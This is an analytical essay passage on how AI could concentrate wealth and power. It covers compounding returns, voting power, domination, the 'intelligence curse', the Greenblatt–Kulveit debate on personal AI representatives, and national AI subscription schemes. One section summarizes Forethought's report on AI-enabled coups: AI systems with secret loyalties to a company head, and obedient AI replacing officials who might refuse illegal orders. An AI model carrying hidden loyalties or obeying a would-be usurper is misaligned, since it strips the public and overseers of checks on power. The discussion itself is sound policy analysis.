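Trammell was less worried about private markets in the later discussion. He estimated that, leaving out the smallest companies, private firms make up well under 20% of the market value of American companies. He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon, and guessed that investing would become easier for ordinary people. The arithmetic supports him, since a large investor who earned 10% on a fifth of his money in private companies and 7% on the rest would average 7.6%. At that rate, the group with 30% of wealth would need about 150 years to reach half. Exclusion from private markets would matter more if some investors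 put most of their money into private companies that succeeded, though many such companies fail.

Imas added that owning AI companies might not be necessary. Electricity enriched the people and firms that used it more than the companies that generated it, whereas much of the money from social media went to the platforms. If AI resembles electricity, a fund that holds shares in every large company will capture much of the gain. Open-weight models make this more likely if they stay only months behind the leading models. But a fund helps only people who can buy into it, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

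### Fortunes that nothing interrupts

Wars and wasteful heirs have often ended large fortunes. In the later discussion, Patel pointed out that fortunes also declined because a few companies have produced most of the economy's growth, and before index funds, a family that failed to own those companies fell behind. New founders also displaced old wealthy families.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* suggests that AI could weaken the forces that erode large fortunes. A more stable world would have fewer wars, and AI systems could manage trusts that stop heirs from spending their inheritance. If future entrepreneurs are AI systems, existing investors will own them, so outsiders will no longer get rich by founding companies.

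Mowshowitz agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises and called it "basic math". But he rejected several of the essay's unstated premises, including that humans will keep the capital and that courts will respect property rights however large the fortune. Obedient AI systems would partly address these objections, since they wouldn't take assets from the people they obey. Governments might still not respect ownership of most of the world's wealth, as property rights have often failed to survive much smaller upheavals.

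Mowshowitz also asked why anyone should mind extreme inequality of wealth, since he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing while somebody else owned a galaxy. But he granted that people have good reason to fear great wealth because it can turn into political power.

A government could stop a lead from growing without making everyone equal. If one group's wealth grew at 10% a year and everyone else's at 7%, a yearly tax of about 2.7% on the faster-growing wealth would keep each group's share of total wealth constant. If the faster-growing wealth grew at 17%, the tax would have to be about 8.5%. Trammell and Patel recommend taxing large fortunes worldwide, because owners would otherwise move their investments to a country with lower taxes. Albrecht replied that even a worldwide tax can't stop owners from spending their money instead of investing it.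 As long as workers need machines to be productive, less investment means lower wages. The tax could reduce inequality of wealth and still hurt workers, at least until machines can do the work without them.

### Data feedback

An AI system's advantage can also compound through data. If a letting company's AI agent negotiates 10,000 leases a year, it can record which offers tenants accept, and its developer can train the next version on the results. If the better agent attracts more landlords, it will negotiate more leases and produce more data. A tenant who negotiates one lease a year learns very little by comparison.

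More data does not necessarily produce a growing lead. Suppose every tenfold increase in data halves an agent's mistakes. If a company has ten times as much data as its competitor, its agent makes half as many mistakes. If both companies then increase their data tenfold, both agents halve their mistakes, and the leader's agent still makes half as many as the competitor's. The leader pulls further ahead only if it keeps attracting customers at a faster rate than its competitor. Tenants could also benefit from accumulated data if one agent served thousands of them and learned from all their negotiations.

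Individual steps in this process have already happened. Training on bargaining made one model a much better negotiator, and ZipRecruiter earned more by using data from its random price tests. Neither result shows a complete loop, in which better performance brings in more data that improves performance again. Patel suggested that models able to learn on the job would strengthen the loop, since a widely used model would learn more, but he treated this as an open question about future technology.

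### AI that improves AI

AI companies already use their models to help build new ones. This could turn a small lead into a large one, but only if it speeds up the leader more than its competitors.

Suppose a company is half a year's work behind the leader, measured at today's speed. If AI makes both companies work twice as fast, the competitor is still half a year's work behind, but it can now do that work in three months. If AI triples the leader's speed but only doubles the competitor's, the leader does three years' work in the next year and the competitor does two, so the gap grows to a year and a half of work. A company might get such an advantage by keeping its best model for its own researchers, as OpenAI did for a time with the model that wrote its mathematical proofs.

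Competitors can narrow the gap by hiring the leader's staff, reading its published research or using the models it sells. Companies already use AI to develop AI, but a lead that grows as a result is still a projection. A stable gap of a few months between the best open-weight and closed models would be evidence against a growing lead, though imperfect evidence, because outsiders can't compare models that companies keep to themselves.

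If one company's lead in AI kept growing, the effect on people who don't control an AI system would depend mainly on who the company let use its models and at what price. If it sold its best model cheaply to everyone, tenants and landlords, for example, could gain equally from it.

### Studies in which weaker workers gained most

Skill at using AI would compound if skilled people gained more from it, and so practised more and became even more skilled. The first step requires AI to help stronger performers most, but most workplace studies so far have found that it helps weaker performers most.

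The best-known example is a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, first circulated in 2023 and published in final form in 2025. It followed 5,172 workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. On average, they solved 15% more problems per hour. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the gain as about 30–34% among novices and less skilled workers, with hardly any change among the most experienced. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) notes that the assistant seems to have passed on the habits of the best workers. The same paper reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where AI improved conversations with customers but did not solve more of their problems, and disrupted the work of top performers.

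Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI also narrows differences between people with more and less education. Between September and November 2025, they asked 1,174 Argentine adults to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution in an email to their boss. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Participants with more education outscored those with less by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.139 with it, a reduction of about three-quarters.

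Participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Those with less education did slightly better if they had used the assistant earlier, by 0.171 standard deviations, so they hadn't just relied on it to think for them. They still scored 0.200 standard deviations below more educated participants who had also used it. Among people who had relied heavily on the assistant, only those who had also worked hard on the task did much better afterwards.

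The chat records offer some support for the worry about skill, since more educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) treats working with AI as a skill of its own, but finds that brief training and guidance reduced differences in performance without lowering the average. If training is that effective, people who start out unskilled at using AI need not stay behind.

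### Kenyan entrepreneurs

Stronger performers gained most in a Kenyan experiment that Otis, Clarke and colleagues first reported in February 2024, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops. Half got an AI adviser on WhatsApp that used GPT-4, and the other half got ordinary business-training guides. The researchers tracked revenue and profit for about two and a half months, according to Columbia Business School.

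The AI adviser made no clear difference on average. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser reduced the performance of initially weak businesses by nearly 10% and may have improved that of strong ones by over 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. Owners of weaker businesses more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which cost them money without fixing the underlying problem. Owners of stronger businesses chose suggestions that fitted their circumstances.

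The type of work probably explains much of the difference from the customer-support study. A support worker gets a suggested reply to a specific question and soon sees whether it helps, while a shop owner has to choose among many plausible ideas and may not learn for months whether the choice was right. Newer models may give better advice than GPT-4 did, but users will still have to decide which advice to follow. Experience helps even in some technical work. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) reports that less experienced programmers use AI more, but Cruces and colleagues cite research on more than 160,000 developers showing that the productivity gains went mainly to experienced ones.

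Inequality can also first fall and then rise as AI improves. This happens in many of the cases that Benzell and Myers (2026) modelled in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, where workers either do a task themselves or delegate it to a machine. Suppose a worker's output is her skill at drafting multiplied by her skill at judging the result. Ana scores 6 and 5, so she produces 30. Ben scores 2 and 6, so he produces 12. An AI system that drafts at level 5 raises Ben to 30 and is no use to Ana, so they become equal. One that drafts at level 10 raises Ana to 50 and Ben to 60, because both now delegate the drafting and Ben has better judgement.

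Other models predict that the narrowing will last. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) projects that AI will reduce wage inequality whether it progresses slowly or quickly, because it makes jobs simple enough for less skilled workers to do. Adopting AI costs those workers the most, which weakens this effect but doesn't cancel it.

### From a single gain to a growing lead

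A smaller gap in performance need not mean a smaller gap in income. Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that such experiments leave out several ways AI affects the distribution of income. For example, a novice who solves a third more problems per hour may get no raise. Her employer may instead keep the gain or hire fewer people. AI could then make workers more equal to one another while widening the gap between them and the company's owners.

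The experiments also mostly measure a single change rather than a growth rate. Suppose one Kenyan shop earns $200 a month and a weaker one earns $100. If AI raises the stronger shop's earnings by 15% and lowers the weaker one's by 10%, they earn $230 and $90, and the ratio between them rises from 2 to about 2.6. The ratio would stay there if nothing else changed, but it would reach about 23 after ten years if the same percentage changes happened every year. To find out whether the ratio keeps rising, researchers would have to follow the same shops for several years.

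## When a relative loss of influence becomes concentration of power

Whether a relative loss of influence amounts to a concentration of power depends on whether "power" means a share of resources, the ability to decide outcomes, or the ability to interfere in other people's lives unchecked. A group can own a growing share of a country's wealth for decades and still need other people's agreement for everything it does. One more small gain may then free it from that need.

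### Shares and deciding votes

Suppose three investors own the company that runs a town's AI systems, and they settle every question by a majority of shares. At first they hold 40%, 35% and 25%, so none of them can decide alone and any two can outvote the third. The largest investor then buys more shares, and the holdings become 48%, 32% and 20%. Any two can still outvote the third, so the purchase doesn't change who decides. After another purchase, the holdings are 52%, 30% and 18%, and the largest investor can decide every question even if the other two vote together.

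The *Banzhaf index*, which John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, measures this. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the index takes each voter's chance of changing the result when every other voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, then scales these chances so that they add up to 1.

| Shares | Chance of deciding the vote | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
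| 48, 32, 20 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 52, 30, 18 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

When none of the three investors has a majority, each one's vote decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree, which happens half the time. The smallest investor's stake could fall from 25% to 20% without any loss of power, but it could then lose all its power if its stake fell to 18%.

This has happened to real voters. In the council that governed the European Economic Community from 1958, the six member countries had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. Luxembourg's single vote could never matter, because the other countries' votes always added up to an even number and so never to 11. Moravian University's *Calculating Power* describes a New York county board on which three districts each had a third of the power and the other three had none, including North Hempstead, which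 had 21 of the 115 votes.

Changing the voting rule can restore some influence without changing anybody's share. If the three investors needed a two-thirds majority, the one with 52% would need the support of at least one other. The index would then be 60% for the largest investor and 20% for each of the others. But the largest could still veto anything, and the index doesn't measure veto power well. Some decisions of the International Monetary Fund need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them alone with its 17.5%. De Raaij and colleagues cite an estimate that its share of Banzhaf power under that rule is only 6.5%. The share is this low because the few coalitions that reach 85% need nearly all their members, so small countries are decisive almost as often as large ones.

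An actor can also decide most questions with far less than a majority if everyone else is disorganised. Suppose one investor has 20% of the shares and 800 people have 0.1% each. If the 800 vote independently and at random, their yes votes will nearly always come to between 35% and 45% of all shares, so the large investor decides almost every vote. If the 800 formed a single bloc, the large investor would decide nothing. Real people don't vote at random, and whenever two-thirds of the 800 agree, they win however the large investor votes.

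### Power without a check

A landlord with one vote in a thousand can still have a lot of power over his tenants. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". He calls being subject to that capacity *domination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates it with a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. The slave is better off than one with a cruel master, but he is still dominated, because his master could start interfering at any time.

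By this standard, a landlord who may end a lease whenever he likes dominates his tenant, even if he never evicts anyone and his AI agent is always polite. A law that makes him give notice and prove a good reason in court reduces his power without changing his wealth or his vote. Pettit's followers disagree about what makes power non-arbitrary. Some think power is non-arbitrary if well-known rules reliably constrain it, while others think the people affected must also share in controlling it.

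The definition may cover too much. Any two of the three investors could combine against the third, and any crowd could overpower one person, so everybody might seem to dominate everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes one answer, distinguishing a merely possible coalition from a group that has already worked out, or is about to work out, how to act together. Landlords who set rents through the same program come close to being such a group, unlike a thousand tenants who have never met.

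For anyone trying to foresee a loss of influence, the capacity to interfere with others matters more than actual or attempted interference, because by the time somebody uses that capacity, people may no longer be able to take it away. Some philosophers argue, perhaps rightly, that the word "domination" should cover only actual or attempted interference, since otherwise a strong man would dominate his neighbours by living next door.

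### Tests for the threshold

If power is concentrated once people can no longer block, replace or escape the few who decide, four questions can test for it:

1. *Block:* can the people affected stop a decision before it takes effect, for example by voting, striking or going to court?
2. *Replace:* can they remove whoever decides?
3. *Leave:* can they go somewhere the decision doesn't reach?
4. *Reverse:* can they undo it afterwards?

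As with an insurance appeal, a remedy that costs more than the harm is no protection, so the answers have to include a price. Roughly,

largest harm that people will put up with = cost of the cheapest remedy that works.

Suppose the tenant's landlord adds an unjustified charge to her bill. She could get it cancelled at a tribunal, which would take $500 worth of her time, or move out, which would cost $3,000. The landlord can then overcharge her by almost $500 before she has a reason to act. If the tribunal closes, he can overcharge her by almost $3,000. If every other landlord in the city adds the same charge, moving no longer helps, and the only limit is what she can pay. He has gained much more power over her without becoming any wealthier.

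A relative loss of influence becomes a concentration of power when people can no longer afford any effective remedy in matters they can't do without. There is no fixed share of wealth at which this happens. People will disagree about which matters are essential, and the line will be blurred even when they agree. If the stronger side's wealth keeps growing faster than everyone else's, a remedy that people can afford today may be unaffordable in ten years.

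### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how people could lose such remedies without anyone setting out to remove them. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think governments look after people partly because governments need their work and partly because votes or unrest could threaten those in charge. They apply the same reasoning to companies, which provide meals and laundry for programmers when programmers are needed and scarce. If AI systems did the work, governments would tax the companies that use them, and schools and free laundry would no longer pay for themselves.

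The economic loss would then reduce people's political influence too. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would not disrupt anything. Emigrating would also be harder, since countries admit migrants largely because they want their labour. People would keep their votes but have fewer other ways to put pressure on officials who ignored them.

The evidence comes mainly from countries that depend on oil or minerals. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by how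 much rulers had to fear revolt. Oman's sultan faced a credible threat and shared the money, while a ruler who felt safe could keep it.

This supports only part of the argument. It suggests that rulers who don't need people's work may neglect them, but also that a government funded by oil can still serve people if they have some other power over it. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect anyone once a state had AI surveillance and armed drones, and they point out that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can reverse them later. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

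Democracy does seem to help if it is established before the resource wealth arrives. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. Norway fits this pattern, and so does Botswana, which held elections before it began mining diamonds and has held them ever since.

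Researchers still dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for growing resource income to make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harmful effect appeared only after about 1980, once governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept far more of the money. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the income, and the same may be true of AI. Comparisons between countries can also mislead, because a badly governed country may depend on oil as a result of failing to develop other industries.

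Some of Drago and Laine's examples are weak. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where most people are extremely poor despite minerals worth $24 trillion. But those minerals are still in the ground, and the country has also suffered decades of war. Drago and Laine also suggest watching whether governments come to rely on AI companies as resource-rich states rely on oil or mining. By their figures, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Congo about a third from mining, so this measure hardly distinguishes one of the best-governed countries from one of the worst.

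Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, since oil runs out and requires people to extract and manage it. But AI could also make it much cheaper to support citizens. If total output quadrupled, a payment to citizens that takes 20% of output today would take 5%, and a ruler might keep everyone comfortable simply to avoid trouble. People would then escape poverty but still depend on the ruler's goodwill.

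### How gradual loss could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about deliberate seizures of power. It considers AI systems that are far more capable than those of 2025 and could outperform top human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later buys. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to overpower everyone else.

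The intelligence curse can happen without anyone plotting a coup, but it could make a coup easier by removing people who might refuse to take part. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each with an 80% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If the government has already replaced 15 of them with AI systems that obey any order, perhaps just to save money, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Real officials don't decide independently, since each one watches what the others do, but a plotter still gains from having fewer of them to persuade.

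People would also have weaker remedies after a coup. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience might fail because AI systems could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace his own supporters with AI systems.

AI systems could also make coups harder. Forethought recommends that developers train them to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, that governments buy military AI from several providers, and that no single person control enough military AI to seize power. Imperfect obedience is desirable in this case, because a system that refuses an illegal order can help prevent a coup, as reluctant guards used to.

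### Davidson's doubts about gradual disempowerment

In *AI-enabled coups*, a post announcing the report, Davidson calls these coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover". He is less worried about a gradual process that leaves no human in charge. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presents as rough notes, he guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

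One of his reasons is that some people would still own the capital and hold the highest offices. He finds it hard to see how a few presidents and company heads would lose control if truthful AI advisers warned them what was coming. They would be few enough to reach an agreement, and each would have a reason to keep it because they would deal with one another repeatedly. He also expects a slow process to give people time to understand it and respond with AI's help, whereas an AI-enabled coup might not.

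Several people replied under his essay, including some who had worked on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. One pointed out that formal power can become empty. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. In the same way, AI systems might serve a government department as an institution rather than the minister who nominally runs it. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were both executed. The British example therefore shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it doesn't show that powerful people give up power without noticing.

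Other replies questioned whether leaders would listen or cooperate. Politicians already ignore good advisers. Leaders may also fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all because they can't agree on how to divide the gains. Some might knowingly let AI systems take over after a century in exchange for wealth and power until then. Davidson answered that leaders would at least have a strong incentive to keep control, and that people could watch the process and react.

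Davidson's case is the stronger one for presidents and company heads, who would have the best AI systems, the best information and the most to lose. It does little to reassure anyone else, because he accepts that most people could gradually lose influence to such an elite without anyone trying to seize power. His factor of ten compares two outcomes that are both bad for the tenant. His point about having time to respond is also less convincing for her. Leaders who are warned late can still act because they still have their power, but people who notice the problem only after their strikes have stopped working have already lost one way to respond.

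### A rich majority with votes but no leverage

Suppose an AI company earns $800 million a year in a town of 1,000 people. The town taxes a tenth of this and gives each resident $80,000. Nobody works, everybody is comfortable, and everybody has one vote. The residents are weak in terms of income, since the company's owners keep nine times as much as all of them together, but they control the town through their votes.

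The residents can't block anything by striking, and they can leave only by giving up the $80,000. But they can elect a council that sets the tax. Suppose they vote to raise it from 10% to 15%, which would cost the company $40 million a year, and the company objects. If officials collect the money anyway, the residents still have real power, despite their small share of income and their lack of work. If the company also runs the town's tax records and police robots and can refuse to pay, the vote doesn't bind it. Power is then already concentrated, even though nobody is poor and elections still take place.

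Observers can't tell from a year without conflict which of these towns the residents live in, because both companies pay the $80,000 as long as nobody asks for more. They would need to look at conflicts, for example by checking whether recent votes required the owners to pay a lot of money and whether the owners paid.

The size of the payment doesn't settle the matter either. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that owners dominate workers even when a basic income lets the workers give up employment. This is convincing where the company can stop the payments whenever it likes, since the residents then resemble the slave with the kind master. It may go too far where residents can enforce the tax through courts and officials who answer to them. But even those residents would have no other remedy if officials ignored an election, whereas today's workers can strike.

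### A dominant provider that users can leave

A company that supplies AI assistants to 80% of the population has limited power over its users if they can move to a rival in an afternoon, taking their records with them, and the rival's assistant is nearly as good. If the company doubles its price or starts favouring sponsors, and users notice, they leave. Its share is large because people like the product, and it has less power over them than a landlord has over a tenant who can't afford to move.

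This holds only if many users can leave at once. Suppose 80 million people pay the company $20 a month, and its rivals have enough computing power to take on 5 million more. Any one user can switch to a rival, but no more than 5 million can switch in total. If the company raises its price to $25 and loses those 5 million, its monthly revenue rises from $1.6 billion to almost $1.9 billion. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a similar situation in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), where ten people are locked in a room with a key that any of them may use, but only one can get out. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* likewise argues that workers can have reasonable alternatives and still be subject to structural domination.

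A regulator could estimate the danger by asking how many users the rivals could take on within a month and how much each user would lose by switching. Open-weight models would help if someone had the hardware to run them for millions of new users. The estimate may also differ between customers. A student can switch assistants within hours, while a government that runs its courts, benefits and army on one company's systems might need years, and the company could demand a great deal from it in the meantime.

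Even perfect freedom to switch protects only the company's customers. If every letting company in the tenant's city uses the same provider's agent, her landlord can take his business elsewhere as soon as he is unhappy with the agent, but she can't, because she isn't a customer. To stop the agent from treating her badly, she would have to leave the city, win in court or persuade the council to act.

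## A universal entitlement to capable AI assistance

The council could also give every resident, including the tenant, an AI agent. A *universal entitlement* to AI assistance would guarantee everyone the use of a capable system, whatever they earn. How much influence this would restore depends partly on what it guarantees, since a year's subscription would help a tenant facing eviction much less than an agent that handles her whole case.

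### Four kinds of guarantee

The simplest entitlement is a *subscription*. The government pays for a commercial plan, and residents use it like other customers. This can start quickly, but the provider decides what the plan includes, so the government doesn't secure a particular level of capability. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped including its Fable 5 model in the limits of its $20 plan. In December, OpenAI added dots, its always-on assistant, to the $20 ChatGPT Plus plan. Lacsina's *From finding deals to tracking bills* lists house hunting and managing bills among the assistant's uses.

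The government could instead guarantee a *share of computing power*. Sam Altman suggested this on the All-In podcast in May 2024 and called it "universal basic compute". Each person would get a slice of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model, which they could use, resell or donate. A fixed share has the advantage of growing with the total. Resale would also benefit people who don't want AI, but a tenant who is short of money might sell her share to the letting company. If 1,000 residents split a tenth of their town's computing power equally, each gets 0.01% of the total, and a company that buys the shares of 500 residents controls another 5%.

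A *public model* is one that a public body builds and lets everyone use. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released one called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They published its parameters, training data and training methods, so no company can withdraw it or secretly change copies people have already downloaded. But Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out. Anyone may run it, but the larger version needs expensive hardware, and the release doesn't guarantee people the computing power they need.

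Finally, the government could guarantee *representation in particular disputes*, as legal aid does. The tenant would get an agent when she received an eviction notice or a benefits office stopped her payments. Because people rarely need this kind of help, the same budget could pay for a much better agent each time.

### National schemes in December 2026

Several governments already give some of their residents AI subscriptions or accounts.

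| Country | Who qualifies | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Malta | Residents and citizens aged 14 and over who finish a two-hour course | ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Copilot for a year |
| Singapore | Citizens aged 18 and over who finish an eligible course | One premium AI tool for six months |
| Malaysia | 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 who finish a series of courses | Selected AI tools for three months |
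| Estonia | Upper secondary students and their teachers | ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools |
| United Arab Emirates | University students aged 18 and over | Google AI Plus for a year |

Malta's scheme comes closest to a universal entitlement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership to "roll out ChatGPT Plus to all Maltese citizens", but the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026) says that people have to finish a course first. In the first seven weeks, 15,839 people finished it, according to BusinessNow.mt's *15,839 complete ‘AI for Everyone’ programme since its launch*. The Maltese-language newspaper Illum reported that by early November about 32,000 people, roughly 6% of the population, had finished, out of 50,000 applicants.

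Those who finish don't gain a lasting right, because the terms in MDIA's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)* make each licence revocable and don't oblige MDIA, the public authority that runs the scheme, to pay for a second year. The public can't judge whether the scheme is good value, because the government has refused to publish its agreement with OpenAI, offering only to show it to an opposition politician in confidence. ChatGPT Plus normally costs €23 a month, according to heise online's *Malta's residents can use OpenAI or Microsoft AI for free*, so 32,000 subscriptions for a year would cost about €8.8 million at the list price.

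The Government of Singapore's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* limits each citizen to one free subscription, and the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports that the scheme will run for three years. The scheme is meant to make workers more comfortable with AI, so the Ministry of Manpower's *Written answer to PQ on complimentary subscription to premium AI tools* describes plans to track how many people take up the offer, how they use the tools and what they think of AI. These figures won't show whether users got lower rents or won more appeals. Malaysia's smaller scheme will offer another 100,000 subscriptions in 2027, according to Lowyat.NET's *Budget 2027*.

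Estonia's AI Leap programme covers only schools and is funded jointly by the state and private companies, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Leap Estonia*. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* says it reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. Fewer people used it at first. In May 2026, Estonia's education minister said that about half of the 20,000 students were using the platform, Fintech Baltic reports. Estonia also set conditions for using AI in schools. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, students' conversations can't be used to train the model, and the app must be able to recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the student to Estonian support services.

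The widely reported plan to give everyone in the United Arab Emirates free ChatGPT Plus appears to be a misunderstanding. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced that the country would be the first to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". Khaleej Times traced the rumour to that phrase and noted that it doesn't promise anyone a free Plus subscription. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* says OpenAI did promise the whole country a free enhanced version. But OpenAI later clarified that the deal didn't include free personal subscriptions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UAE signs partnership with OpenAI for nationwide ChatGPT access*.

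The UAE does have a confirmed offer for students, described in Khaleej Times' *UAE announces free Google Gemini subscription plan for university students* (2026). The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi signed new agreements with OpenAI in November. An agreement to use AI in government offices doesn't by itself give residents an agent that works for them.

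### What an entitlement would cost

In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Sol cost $10 per million output tokens. At that price, a daily allowance of 100,000 output tokens would cost $1 a day per person, or $365 a year. Providing it to 100 million adults would cost $36.5 billion a year, about half a percent of what the US federal government spends. Each person's agent could use the allowance to write five reports a day, each the length of the landlord's lease analysis.

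This estimate leaves out the tokens the agent reads. The landlord's agent read ten tokens for every token it wrote. At the same ratio, each person's agent would read a million tokens a day, which would add $2 a day at Sol's input price. The annual cost would rise to $1,095 per person and $109.5 billion in total. GPT-6 Astra would cost five times as much, or about $548 billion. Buying everyone a $20 monthly subscription would cost $24 billion a year before any discount, but subscriptions have usage limits that the provider can change.

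How the cost changed over time would depend on how the law defined "capable". If it guaranteed today's level of performance, the price could fall by a factor of five to ten a year, the recent rate found by Gundlach and colleagues. The $1,095 would become $110 to $219 after a year. If it guaranteed the best model on the market, the price could at least triple each year, and the $5,475 for Astra would become more than $16,000 after a year. Under the cheaper guarantee, the tenant would eventually have a system that handles forms very well but is far weaker than her landlord's.

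### Greenblatt's case for personal representatives

*The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes the best-known case that personal agents would prevent most disempowerment. Greenblatt thinks concerns about disempowerment would be largely resolved if every person had an aligned AI representative that could compete with everyone else's, and got it before losing much influence. The representative would advise its user and act on their instructions, so they could invest as well as richer people do. It could also warn them when, for example, voters were about to lose control of a government or shareholders of a company. The strategy-stealing assumption would then no longer fail because some people lack capable AI.

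Greenblatt also wants to require developers to let other companies align and fine-tune their models. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes a model's parameters, and it can alter the model's behaviour much more than instructions can. A tenants' union could then take the strongest commercial model, train it to serve tenants and offer it to its members. Other organisations could offer their own versions, and they would all compete on how faithfully their models served users. The original developer would still be paid whenever someone used one of these versions.

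Developers might sabotage such a rule by offering poor access. Greenblatt therefore suggests that outsiders inspect the access or, more robustly, that developers hand their models' parameters to several secure organisations that would provide access instead. He compares this with rules that separate telephone networks from the services that run on them. Developers would still have to block uses such as making biological weapons, but they couldn't use their terms of service to control much else. He prefers this approach to publishing the strongest models' parameters, which he thinks would be hard to bring about and dangerous.

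The proposal would do more to make assistants loyal to their users than to make them equally capable. A commenter pointed out that developers would keep their profits and could still use better models internally than anyone could buy. Another replied that competition among the fine-tuned versions might drive prices down. To narrow the gap between internal and public models, Greenblatt would press developers to release new models more often, which would help only if they released the ones they use themselves.

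Greenblatt wrote the essay in about an hour and a half and ranks other AI risks higher. He rejects measures that merely make people more productive with AI, because companies already have strong incentives to develop them.

### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered Greenblatt in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025). He agrees that representatives would help somewhat, but objects that companies and governments would have them too and could spend far more on computing. Guaranteeing every citizen a minimum of AI assistance would not close this gap.

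Kulveit expects AI to shift the balance of power further toward companies, which can already hire better lawyers than most people can. At present, a company does its thinking with human brains, so a person who takes it to court faces other humans and can sometimes outwit them. But the gap between the best AI system a company can afford and her cheap one may be much larger than the gap between its best lawyer and her.

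Machine thinking may also suit companies better than individuals. Kulveit writes that "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you". A company spreads its thinking across many employees, who forget things, misunderstand each other and wait for approval. AI systems could share information instantly and work on a single plan. A person's brain is already good at being that person, so she has less to gain from the change.

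Kulveit's third objection applies even if a company's agents are no better than the tenant's, just more numerous. The company can design its agents to work together towards its goals. A million citizens' agents serve people who want different things, so they may fail to act together even when every citizen would benefit. He concludes that people also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

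Some evidence supports the first objection. Kulveit wanted experiments on bargaining between unequal AI systems, but his group had to abandon most of its own for lack of money. Later experiments by others found a real but limited disadvantage for the side with the weaker system. In Project Deal, for example, a stronger agent for the seller raised prices by about 13% of the average. That loss is far from total, though a company that spent thousands of times as much as its opponent might gain more. The claim that machine thinking favours companies is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

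### Answers to Kulveit

One commenter answered that agents with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. This argument has some merit, since 900 households fail to pool their savings partly because they have to find each other and agree on terms. Agents could do much of this overnight. But they can't remove real disagreements between their users, and a clever agent may also be better at holding out for a larger share. Nobody knows whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone involved gets smarter.

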